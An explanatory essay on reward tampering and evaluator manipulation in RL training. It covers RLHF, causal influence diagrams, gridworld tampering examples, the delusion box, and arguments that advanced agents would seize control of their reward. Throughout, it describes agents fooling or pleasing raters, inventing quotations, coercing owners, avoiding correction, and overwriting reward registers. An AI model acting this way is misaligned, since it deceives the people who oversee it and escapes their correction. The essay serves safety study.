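# What an unhackable reward channel prevents, and what it leaves open: reward tampering and the manipulation of evaluators

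## How a verdict becomes a reward, and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the *agent*, by letting it act, giving it a number (the reward), and adjusting it slightly to make high rewards more likely in future. For some tasks a program can work out the reward, as a chess program can detect checkmate. For many others, such as summarising a report or giving advice, nobody knows how to write that program, so the reward has to come from an *evaluator* who forms an opinion of the work. The evaluator may be a human rater, a user of the product, or another AI model acting as a judge.

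An agent in this position can score well without doing its task. It can tamper with the system that computes and stores its reward, or it can get the evaluator to rate its work more highly than it deserves. Good computer security stops the tampering but not the inflated rating, because that rating is sent through the same channel as a deserved one.

### From an answer to a number in memory

In an experiment from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), for example, an assistant receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments, so a little under 4,000 English words) and a question about it with two candidate answers. It picks one and writes an argument for it. A rater then gets the same material and the assistant's argument, and has three minutes to decide which answer is right. Reading the whole passage in that time would require more than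 1,200 words a minute, roughly five times the usual speed, so the rater has to skim, search for a key phrase and rely on the argument. Raters earn $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gives them a reason to try.

Suppose the rater's decision sets the assistant's reward directly. Then the reward comes about like this:

1. The agent produces an output, here a choice and a paragraph of argument.
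2. The evaluator sees the output, along with whatever else the interface shows.
3. The evaluator issues a *verdict*. Wen and colleagues' raters stated how confident they were that the assistant was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.
4. The *reward channel* carries the verdict to the agent as a number. The channel is all the code, memory and connections along the way: the web form, the network, the script that turns "75% sure" into a 1.
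5. The *reward register*, a place in memory at the end of the channel, holds the number.
6. The training algorithm reads the register and adjusts the agent, so that outputs like this one become more common after a 1 and rarer after a 0.

The correct answer is not in this list, so correctness affects the reward only as far as the rater can recognise it in three minutes. The dataset does include a correct answer for each question, which three to five people settled without a time limit. A score based on that answer is the *intended reward*, the score the work would get if it were measured by what the designers want. Collecting it for every practice answer costs too much, so training uses a *proxy reward* in its place.

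### Feedback at scale

Training uses too many answers for developers to pay people to rate them all, even at three minutes each. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. Next they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a second model to those choices. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the second model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. Lambert now treats RLHF as one of a wider set of techniques, which includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks that can be checked automatically. RLHF still dominates for matters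 of style or preference that are hard to quantify.

The second model in this recipe is the *reward model*. The standard way to fit one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*) and assumes that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ with probability

P(*y*₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)])).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model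 as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. It adds that the comparisons don't fully determine the model's scores for answers unlike those the raters compared. A reward model also learns the raters' weaknesses. If hurried people tend to approve a confident argument, a model that predicts their approval will score confidence highly. When an assistant is trained, the reward model scores its answers in place of the rater, as it did when Wen and colleagues trained their question-answering assistant. Human raters tested that assistant afterwards.

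Optimizing for a proxy in this way risks the failure described by Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern. With the document questions, a rater's approval may track correctness fairly well when the arguments haven't been selected for their ability to win approval, but training selects them for that ability.

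How much damage optimisation does depends on the grader's errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the goal plus an error, and model optimisation as keeping only the cases where *M* exceeds a rising threshold. If *G* and *ξ* both follow bell curves and *G* varies more, the average of *G* keeps rising with *M*, even though the correlation between them fades to zero among the remaining cases. They call this outcome benign. In another case, the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and large errors go with poor work. The average of *G* then sinks to its minimum as *M* rises, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from excellent work. A grader's safety under optimisation therefore depends more on how bad its worst mistakes are, and whether the agent can find them, than on its average accuracy.

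The pattern of early gains and later losses occurs in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a stronger one. The outcome also depends on the agent's ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a proxy with only modest information about the true goal can improve on the status quo when the agent is weak enough, but leads to catastrophe when a sufficiently capable agent maximises it.

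### An agent outside its world, and an agent inside it

The discussion so far has assumed, as textbook theory does, that the number in the register is the one the evaluator's verdict produced. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of open problems in the theory of agents, explains this assumption with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and nothing he does in the game can reach his brain. A *Cartesian* agent, named after Descartes's division between mind and body, is likewise separate from its world, with fixed inputs and outputs. The survey calls such agents "dualistic", and its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser.

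Emmy, on the other hand, acts in the real world. She is an *embedded* agent, meaning that she is smaller than her surroundings and made of the same material, can reason about herself and change herself, and has no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin. An AI system that runs on real hardware is in Emmy's position. Its reward is a physical state of a memory chip, so an agent with broad enough influence over its surroundings can affect the chip.

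*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world with this property. In an ordinary simulator, the reward reaches the agent by a route outside the simulation. In *REALab*, the register is a pair of blocks on the floor, and the reward is the difference between their positions along one axis, so an agent can change its reward by pushing a block. Pushing one block corrupts a single reading until the next update, but pushing the block from which the agent measures also corrupts every later reading.

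Current language-model agents look Cartesian by design. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as a trained model that emits text, surrounded by ordinary software that parses the text, runs tools, stores memories and enforces permissions. But this boundary exists only because engineers maintain it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which classifies agents by what they value on either side of such a boundary, acknowledges that it is "part of the map, not the territory". An assistant with permission to run code on the machine that logs its scores has a way to cross the boundary.

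An agent can also influence its reward by persuading its evaluator, which no permission setting prevents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists persuasion among the ways a system that only gives advice can still exert control. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* raises the same worry about an agent that picks whatever action earns the most human approval, since such an agent has a reason to convince its overseer that it is conscious and deserves reward.

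### What the unhackable channel assumes

The *unhackable channel* is the assumption that the engineers have drawn the boundary around the reward perfectly. Write *x* for the task and *y* for the agent's output. The evaluator's verdict is *v* = *e*(*x*, *y*), and the number in the register is *r* = *c*(*v*), where *c* stands for the whole channel. The assumption is then:

- The agent cannot alter *c*. That locks the form that records the verdict, the network, the conversion script, the register, and the memory that holds any of these. Where a reward model stands in for the rater, it locks the model's weights as well. Indirect routes count too, such as talking an administrator into editing the script.
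- The agent can affect *r* only through its permitted output *y*.

The evaluator must still see the output to grade it, and the assumption doesn't require the verdict *e*(*x*, *y*) to equal the intended reward *r*\*(*x*, *y*). If the channel passes verdicts on unchanged, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it ought to get is *e*(*x*, *y*) − *r*\*(*x*, *y*). The agent can influence this gap because it chooses *y*.

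In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a theoretical setup close to this. Their agent prints text on a screen in a sealed room, where an operator reads it and types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent runs on a formally verified operating system (one with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified) with no outside connection, and the argument assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Even so, Cohen and colleagues grant that the agent "has an incentive to provide a convincing solution", and that correctness matters only to the extent that the operator can recognise it.

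They also suggest that the agent might trick the operator into starting a process, after the operator leaves the room, that eventually alters the memory cell where the reward is stored. An unhackable channel excludes this by stipulation, even though the plan involves a human, because its last step changes the memory cell. The channel does not exclude getting the operator to type a 1 for a bad answer.

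Other writers define tampering differently. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard theory makes a "secure feedback assumption", under which the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. This is a much stronger assumption than an unhackable channel because it rules out a misled supervisor as well as a corrupted register, and they use "tampering" for both. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse tampering with causal diagrams. They exclude what they call gaming of the reward function but include improper influence on the feedback that trains it. A result about "tampering" in either paper may therefore concern the computer, the person or both.

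"Unhackable" has a second technical sense that is easy to confuse with this one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies the word to a pair of reward functions. The pair is hackable if one function ranks some policy (a complete way of behaving) above another and the other function ranks them the other way round. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with respect to the true reward, because no increase in the proxy comes with a decrease in the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

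Nobody alters a register in that example. A perfectly secure channel can carry a hackable proxy. The approval of a rater who has three minutes is probably one, since persuasive answers may gain approval while losing accuracy. A theorem in the same paper addresses how rarely a proxy meets the condition. From here on, "unhackable" describes the channel.

### Where each failure sits on the chain

| Link | Does a secure computer protect it? | What can go wrong there |
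|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sees the output | No | Misleading or ingratiating material gets in with the answer |
| The evaluator forms a belief about the work | No | Fooling |
| The evaluator turns that belief into a verdict | No | Pleasing |
| The channel carries the verdict | Yes | Register tampering |
| The register holds the number | Yes | Register tampering |
| The training algorithm uses the number | Yes, against alteration | The algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, deserved or not |

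*Register tampering* is raising the reward by changing the register, the reward code or the memory that holds them. For example, the document assistant could find the file of scores and write a 1 beside each of its own answers. It would then be rewarded for every answer, even if the rater had marked them all wrong.

*Evaluator manipulation* is getting an evaluator to issue a verdict that the work does not merit. It takes two forms, which a single answer can combine. *Fooling* gives the evaluator a false belief about the work. For example, the assistant picks the wrong answer and backs it with an invented quotation, and the rater, with forty seconds left, believes the quotation is in the passage. The natural measure of fooling is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right. *Pleasing* gives the evaluator something it likes instead of what the task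 requires. A rater may approve an answer because it is courteous, or because it agrees with the rater's opinion, without forming any view about the passage. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the rater learns the quotation is invented. A fooled rater would change the verdict, while a pleased one might well let it stand.

A model can learn to mislead its evaluators without intending to, because training strengthens whatever wins approval. Wen and colleagues call this behaviour "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", when it emerges from ordinary RLHF. A proxy can also be exploited without misleading anyone. They cite a summarising model that raised its score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, by writing barely readable summaries. Any human reader would have rejected the summaries, but a secure channel would still have delivered the high scores.

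The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) distinguish wireheading, where an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward, from the reward hacking seen in current systems, where the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly. They argue that wireheading calls for architectures in which agents cannot control their reward signals, while reward hacking calls for better specification of the reward. Neither remedy neatly fits fooling a rater. Because the rater is the measuring instrument, deceiving the rater interferes with the measurement, but no architecture can keep the agent from influencing a rater who has to read its answer.

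## Causal analysis: which failures disappear when the channel is secure

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to draw all the routes from an agent to its reward, which helps identify the ones a secure channel closes. The diagrams show what the agent can affect, what it knows when it acts, and what it is trying to maximise.

### How to read the diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. It has three types of node:

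- A square *decision node* stands for a choice the agent makes, such as its action at one time step.
- A diamond-shaped *utility node* stands for something the agent maximises, such as the reward at one time step. If there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum.
- A round *chance node* stands for anything else that can vary, such as the position of an object or the contents of a file.

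A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. In the simplest case, an action changes the state of the world, and the state determines a reward (*A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂).

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. So influencing *X* can be an instrumental goal only if *X* lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning a route that follows the arrows forwards. Hot weather may put a rater in a bad mood and lower the scores, but no directed path leads from the agent's decisions to the weather, so changing the weather can't be an instrumental goal. The agent may be able to rename its own log files, but if the names don't affect anyone's verdict,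 no path leads from them to the reward, so renaming them can't be an instrumental goal either.

The rule can only exclude goals, because an arrow from *X* to *Y* means only that *Y* may depend on *X*. A path therefore doesn't prove that the agent has any use for it. The conclusions also depend on the diagram being accurate. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Anyone who drew the diagram without knowing about the bug would leave out the arrow from the controller to the score.

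### Tampering with the reward function and with its input

Everitt and colleagues begin with a reward that a program computes. They call this program the *implemented* reward function, to distinguish it from the *intended* one that the designers have in mind. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ the scoring rule in force at that time, and Θ\* the intended scoring rule. Then:

- observed reward: *R*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)
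- intended reward: *R*\*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ\*)

Both lines score the same state, so any difference between them comes from the rule. The rule can change between steps because the user may correct it or the agent's actions may affect it. The agent's possible influence on the rule adds the path *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *R*₂ to the intended path *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂.

*Reward function tampering* uses the added path. The user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. These usually include that the agent leaves the code alone and doesn't interfere with the feedback that trains the function. Strictly defined, an agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

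A reward function rarely has access to the whole state of the world. It usually gets an observation, such as a camera image. Write Φₜ for whatever determines how the state appears in the observation, such as the condition of the lens. In the simplest case:

- observation: *O*ₜ = *O*(*S*ₜ; Φₜ)
- observed reward: *R*ₜ = *R*(*O*ₜ; Θₜ)

*Input tampering* means changing Φₜ beyond the range the designers allowed for. The change affects the reward along the path *A*₁ → Φ₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but the designers expected that. A hypothetical self-driving car would go outside the allowed range if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

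### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

A small grid world is enough to show the first kind of tampering. In the version that DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds* provides as code, an agent moves one cell at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The board has one diamond, three rocks and a goal area of four cells. The task is to get the diamond into the goal area and keep the rocks out, so at each step:

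intended reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

Two switches on the floor hold the reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks. Each is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent walks onto it. The reward that the agent actually receives at each step is:

observed reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

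At the start, the diamond parameter is +1 and the rock parameter is −1, so the reward the agent receives matches the intended reward. An agent that delivers only the diamond earns 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock switch, both parameters become +1, and it can deliver the diamond and all three rocks to earn 1 + 3 = 4 per step. The intended reward is then 1 − 3 = −2 per step. Over fifty steps with the objects in place, the tampering agent earns 200, compared with 50 for an agent that delivers only the diamond, but the intended reward for its behavior is −100.

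Now suppose the engineers lock the switches at their starting values. Each rock in the goal area subtracts a point, so the agent does best by delivering the diamond and earning 1 per step, which is also the intended reward. In the diagram, the lock deletes the arrow from *A*₁ to Θ₂. No directed path from a decision to a reward then passes through the reward function, so changing that function can't be an instrumental goal, however capable the agent is.

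### Fake diamonds on the camera

Everitt and colleagues also describe a board on which the reward depends on a camera. The camera travels with the agent and shows only the four cells above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. In the intended solution, the agent moves once up and once to the right, pushing the only diamond into the goal area for a reward of 1 per step.

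A tile elsewhere on the board adds a fake diamond to the camera's view each time the agent visits it. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to the lens. Four visits fill all four visible cells, and a fifth would remove all the fakes. An agent that makes four visits and then walks to the goal area earns 4 per step, but the intended reward is 0 because the real diamond has not moved. Fetching it would add nothing to the count, since every visible cell already shows a diamond.

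Locking the reward function makes no difference here, because the function correctly counts the four diamonds in the image. Its parameters keep their correct values, its code runs as written, and the register holds the number the code produced.

The engineers could extend the lock to the camera by sealing its electronics and encrypting its cable, but a picture in front of the lens would still work. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the picture leaves the relation between the camera and the world intact. The picture changes the relation between the image and whether there is a diamond in the goal area, which is what the designers care about.

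A similar failure has occurred when a human judged the agent in place of a reward function. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) cites an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that it looked to a non-expert as if it were holding the object.

### The arrows that a lock deletes

Everitt and Hutter draw a separate diagram for the case where a person gives the reward directly, for example with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on a remote control. The intended route goes from the agent's action to the state of the world, then to what the person sees, and then to the button. They add three unintended arrows from the action, one each to the reward signal, the person's observations, and the person. The table combines these with the route through a programmed reward function.

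| Route from the agent's action to its reward | Example | Does a secure channel close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the reward signal | A robot with a reward button on its head bangs its head against a wall | Yes |
| Through the reward function | An agent steps on the rock switch, or writes its own software update | Yes |
| Through what the evaluator sees | An agent tapes fake diamonds to the lens, or plants flattering stories in its supervisor's news feed | No |
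| Through the evaluator | An agent gives its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything | No |
| Through the work itself | An agent delivers the diamond | No, and closing it would leave nothing to reward |

Restricting an agent's outputs removes some ways of manipulating an evaluator that securing the channel leaves in place. A robot that is allowed to move could put tape over a lens. A chatbot that can only produce text can't do that or drug anyone, but it can still invent a quotation.

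The last route, which the designers want the agent to use, can also go wrong. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent scored more by circling a small area and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while crashing into other boats, than it could by racing. The score was a bad measure of racing, so the agent could do this without changing the code that computed the score or the information that code received about the game. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs leave this problem open.

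One of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios is close to a pure test of the unhackable channel. A household robot gets its reward from a remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends the signal over a highly secure, encrypted link. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if its power supply drops. The channel works as intended, since the owner presses the button, and the owner knows exactly how bad the robot's work is. The scenario is closest to pleasing, because the owner gives a high verdict to get something other than good work, though the robot uses a threat rather than a gift.

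### When the lock protects a mistake

The reward function on DeepMind's board was correct at the start, but Everitt and colleagues analyse a harder case in which it starts out wrong. Their board has one diamond, two rocks and a user whose cell is near the agent's starting point. The reward parameters start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, the reverse of what the user wants. If the agent passes through the user's cell, the user corrects both. The agent can also walk around the user, and it can flip either parameter by stepping on it.

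The best strategy for an agent that maximises observed reward depends on what the engineers lock. The rewards below are per step, once the objects are in place.

| Arrangement | Best strategy for the agent | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is locked | Flip the diamond parameter to +1 and deliver everything | 3 | −1 |
| Nobody can change the parameters | Deliver both rocks and leave the diamond | 2 | −2 |
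| Only the user can change them | Walk around the user, then deliver both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Only the user can change them, and the agent can't avoid the user | Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |

When the reward function is wrong, a complete lock can produce a worse result than no lock. Here, the tampering agent at least delivers the diamond along with the rocks, whereas the agent with locked parameters has a reason not to deliver the diamond. Which agent does worse depends on the layout of the board, but a lock that stops everyone from changing the function will always preserve whatever errors it had when the engineers locked it.

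The obvious repair, locking out the agent and leaving the user in control, reopens a causal path, because the agent's movements affect whether the user makes the correction, and the correction affects the reward. Passing through the user's cell would cut the agent's best available reward from 2 to 1, so the agent does better by taking a detour. The detour consists only of permitted movements and involves no tampering with code.

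Avoiding the user counts as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, since one of their conditions for this board is that the agent doesn't walk around the user. It is not register tampering, because the agent alters nothing in the channel. It doesn't quite fit evaluator manipulation either, since the agent gets no undeserved verdict from the user and only keeps an old mistake from being corrected. Only the last arrangement in the table produces the intended result, and it needs both a lock and some assurance that the correction will happen. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when a system learns its reward function from people's feedback and can influence that feedback.

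### Removing the ability or removing the incentive

All the measures so far take away the agent's ability to tamper. Everitt and colleagues call this isolating or encrypting the reward process, and they don't expect it to work indefinitely, since "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". Isolation also doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. On DeepMind's board, an agent that found a way past the lock would still earn 4 per step instead of 1. Assuming an unhackable channel sets aside the doubt about whether the defences will hold.

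Their alternative is to design the agent so that it would gain nothing by tampering. The main proposal, *current-RF optimisation* (RF stands for reward function), goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. A standard agent at time *k* chooses actions to maximise the sum, over future times *t*, of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), which scores each future state by the reward function in force at that future time. A current-RF agent instead maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), which scores every future state by the reward function in force at time *k*.

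Suppose a current-RF agent on DeepMind's board considers flipping the rock switch and delivering everything. Under the present parameters, this plan scores 1 − 3 = −2 per step, while delivering only the diamond scores 1. So the agent leaves the switch alone, even though nothing prevents it from stepping there. In the diagram, the present rule Θₖ comes before the agent's action, so no arrow can run from the action to the rule. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that such an agent did not tamper in a similar grid world where a standard agent quickly learned to.

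A current-RF agent may still resist correction. If it takes into account that changing its reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to preserve the current one. On the board with the wrong starting parameters, such an agent avoids the user and delivers the rocks. An agent that instead plans as if it will always follow its present reward function has no reason to avoid the user. The user is on the direct route to the rocks, so this agent walks through the user's cell, receives the correction and delivers the diamond. The choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

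These results assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read it, the agent might have a reason to change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The agent must also be able to query the reward function, which means finding out what score it would give an imagined future. Everitt and colleagues expect this ability to be fairly easy to add to agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and harder to add to agents without one.

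When a person supplies the reward, there is no program to query, and Everitt and Hutter conclude that most of their tools can't be used. A reward model can be queried, so a current-RF agent trained with one would have no reason to rewrite the model's weights. It would still produce whatever the model scores highly, including outputs that don't deserve a high score.

Input tampering needs a different remedy, because the reward function is intact but receives wrong information. Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still know that the real diamond hasn't moved, so a reward computed from that belief stays at 0. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. If the agent's internal code for "90% sure the task is done" later comes to mean "10% sure", the same reward function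 will reward the opposite behaviour.

The agent's beliefs must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen objects that the solution works only in a known environment, so the designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

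With a human rater, the difficulty arises even if the agent's model is perfect, because the verdict depends on what the rater believes about the work. An assistant may represent internally that a quotation is invented, but the rater will not take this into account unless they find out.

### The delusion box

An agent that can edit its own input is an extreme case of the taped lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what various ideal agents would do with a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent and can change the agent's observations. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box starts by passing everything through unchanged.

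Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of its observation. It can therefore program the box to replace every reward with a 1. The agent isn't certain at first that the box exists, so it compares two options. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box being real, and *m* the average reward it would expect without using it. Using the box is worth more than *p*, because it yields 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth less than *pm* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes a perfect reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

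*p* > 1 / (2 − *m*).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it starts using the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box is real. If it expects an average of 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. Doing well at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, unless honest work yields the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box. One seeks a goal that it recognises from its observations, and the other tries to predict its observations, which is easy if it generates them itself. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it gains from observations that rule out possible worlds, and output it has programmed itself rules out nothing about the world behind the box.

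The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to replace a reward after the environment has issued it. A secure channel prevents this by delivering the issued reward unchanged. The goal-seeking agent feeds false observations to the function that recognises its goal, so its strategy can still work when that function is locked. Its success then depends on whether the function relies on the inputs that the agent can edit.

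If the evaluator has separate inputs, an agent gains nothing by falsifying its own observations and has to falsify the evaluator's instead. Separate inputs may make the problem worse. Everitt and colleagues observe that when an agent shares its observations with the reward function, it has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs the information to choose its own actions. If they share a camera, for example, an agent that blocks it loses its own view too. A human rater looks at the work separately, so an agent can mislead the rater without losing any information.

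### Would an advanced agent intervene in its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would use one of the paths described so far. They start from an ambiguity in what rewards mean. Suppose people send an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this, because every satisfactory event it has learned about came with a reward. An agent that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to test it and then to take control of the process that provides the reward.

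The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a popular version in which the agent's feedback is a number that it sees through a camera. The agent would keep trying to raise the chance that the camera will always record a 1. It could always use more energy to reduce the risk of damage to the camera, so it would compete with humanity for energy.

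Cohen's essay sets out six assumptions behind the argument. A secure channel affects them differently:

1. *A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.* This concerns the agent's ability, which a lock doesn't change.
2. *It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.* This survives for the same reason.
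3. *It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical process that delivers the reward.* Cohen allows that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards might have such a bias. A secure channel doesn't create one, though it does change which hypothesis is useful. Knowing that reward follows a memory cell is no help to an agent that can't reach the cell, but knowing that reward follows the evaluator's verdict is.
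4. *Experiments to tell the hypotheses apart are possible and cheap.* The agent can no longer overwrite the cell and see what happens. It can submit a wrong answer with a persuasive argument and see what score comes back, which costs it at most one bad score.
5. *If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.* An unhackable channel supplies such an argument for the register, because nothing the agent does can alter it. It supplies none for the evaluator.
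6. *An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.* Winning is impossible against a perfect lock. Against a rater it is possible whenever there is some wrong answer that the rater would approve.

The argument for intervention therefore fails for the register but still applies to the evaluator, where a similar ambiguity remains. The agent's rewards are equally consistent with the hypothesis that people want good work and the hypothesis that they want work they rate highly. The two hypotheses predict different rewards only when an evaluator discovers that a verdict was mistaken and the agent's reward reflects that discovery.

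Cohen regards physical containment as a promising way to make the fifth assumption fail. He proposes a sealed room like the one described earlier, with tripwires that end the task if the room's isolation is threatened. This would cut off routes through the outside world, such as sending someone to threaten the operator's family, but the agent would still have a reason to be convincing. Cohen doubts that many developers would go to the trouble. He estimates a 15% chance, which he calls optimistic, that the assumption fails for even a tenth of the very advanced agents run by developers who aren't trying to avoid his argument.

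Critics also dispute the first assumption by arguing that an agent trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward, just as an agent trained to win at chess might only be trying to win at chess. Cohen replies with the case of an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do that, and he sees no reason why it would apply this method only to games. His reply is stronger for agents that must learn new tasks from reward as they go than for a system that has finished training and no longer receives any.

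This dispute matters more for register tampering than for evaluator manipulation. An agent is unlikely to break into a well-defended memory cell without planning to, but ordinary training on approval can lead it to mislead a rater without any plan.

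## Theory: why a secure channel still rewards winning over the judge

With an unhackable channel, the agent's reward is *r* = *c*(*e*(*x*, *y*)), where *e*(*x*, *y*) is the evaluator's verdict on output *y* and *c* is a conversion that the agent can't alter. As long as *c* turns higher verdicts into higher rewards, the agent earns the most by finding the *y* that maximises *e*(*x*, *y*), whatever the exact form of *c*.

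The verdict depends on what the evaluator believes about the work and what the evaluator likes. An agent can raise the verdict by doing better work, but also by changing those beliefs or catering to those preferences, and a given verdict brings the same reward either way. More security can't remove this incentive, because it exists even when the channel is perfectly secure.

### A worked example

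Suppose an agent can solve 30% of the tasks it gets. Its evaluator accepts 95% of right answers, 5% of plainly wrong ones, and 70% of wrong ones that come with a persuasive argument. (These figures are invented for illustration.) An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the agent makes an honest attempt at every task, its average reward is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32.

If it writes a persuasive wrong answer every time, it earns 0.70. It earns more by solving the tasks it can and arguing for a wrong answer on the rest, which gives 0.285 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.775.

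| Strategy | Average reward | Right answers, out of all | Right answers, out of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.32 | 30% | 89% |
| Constant persuasion | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| Solve what it can, persuade on the rest | 0.775 | 30% | 37% |
| Overwrite the register | 1.00 | 0% | No verdict needed |

A secure channel rules out the strategy in the bottom row. The agent's best remaining strategy then earns 0.775, and honest attempts still earn the least.

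Honest attempts would beat constant persuasion if the agent's solution rate exceeded (0.70 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 72%. They would also win if the evaluator accepted fewer than 32% of persuasive wrong answers. Accepting every right answer would not be enough, because it would raise the honest agent only to 0.335.

Greater ability does not remove the incentive to use the mixed strategy, however. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks earns 0.86 by honest attempts and 0.925 if it also argues for its wrong answers. The mixed strategy earns more at any solution rate below 100%, provided that a persuasive wrong answer earns more than a plain one.

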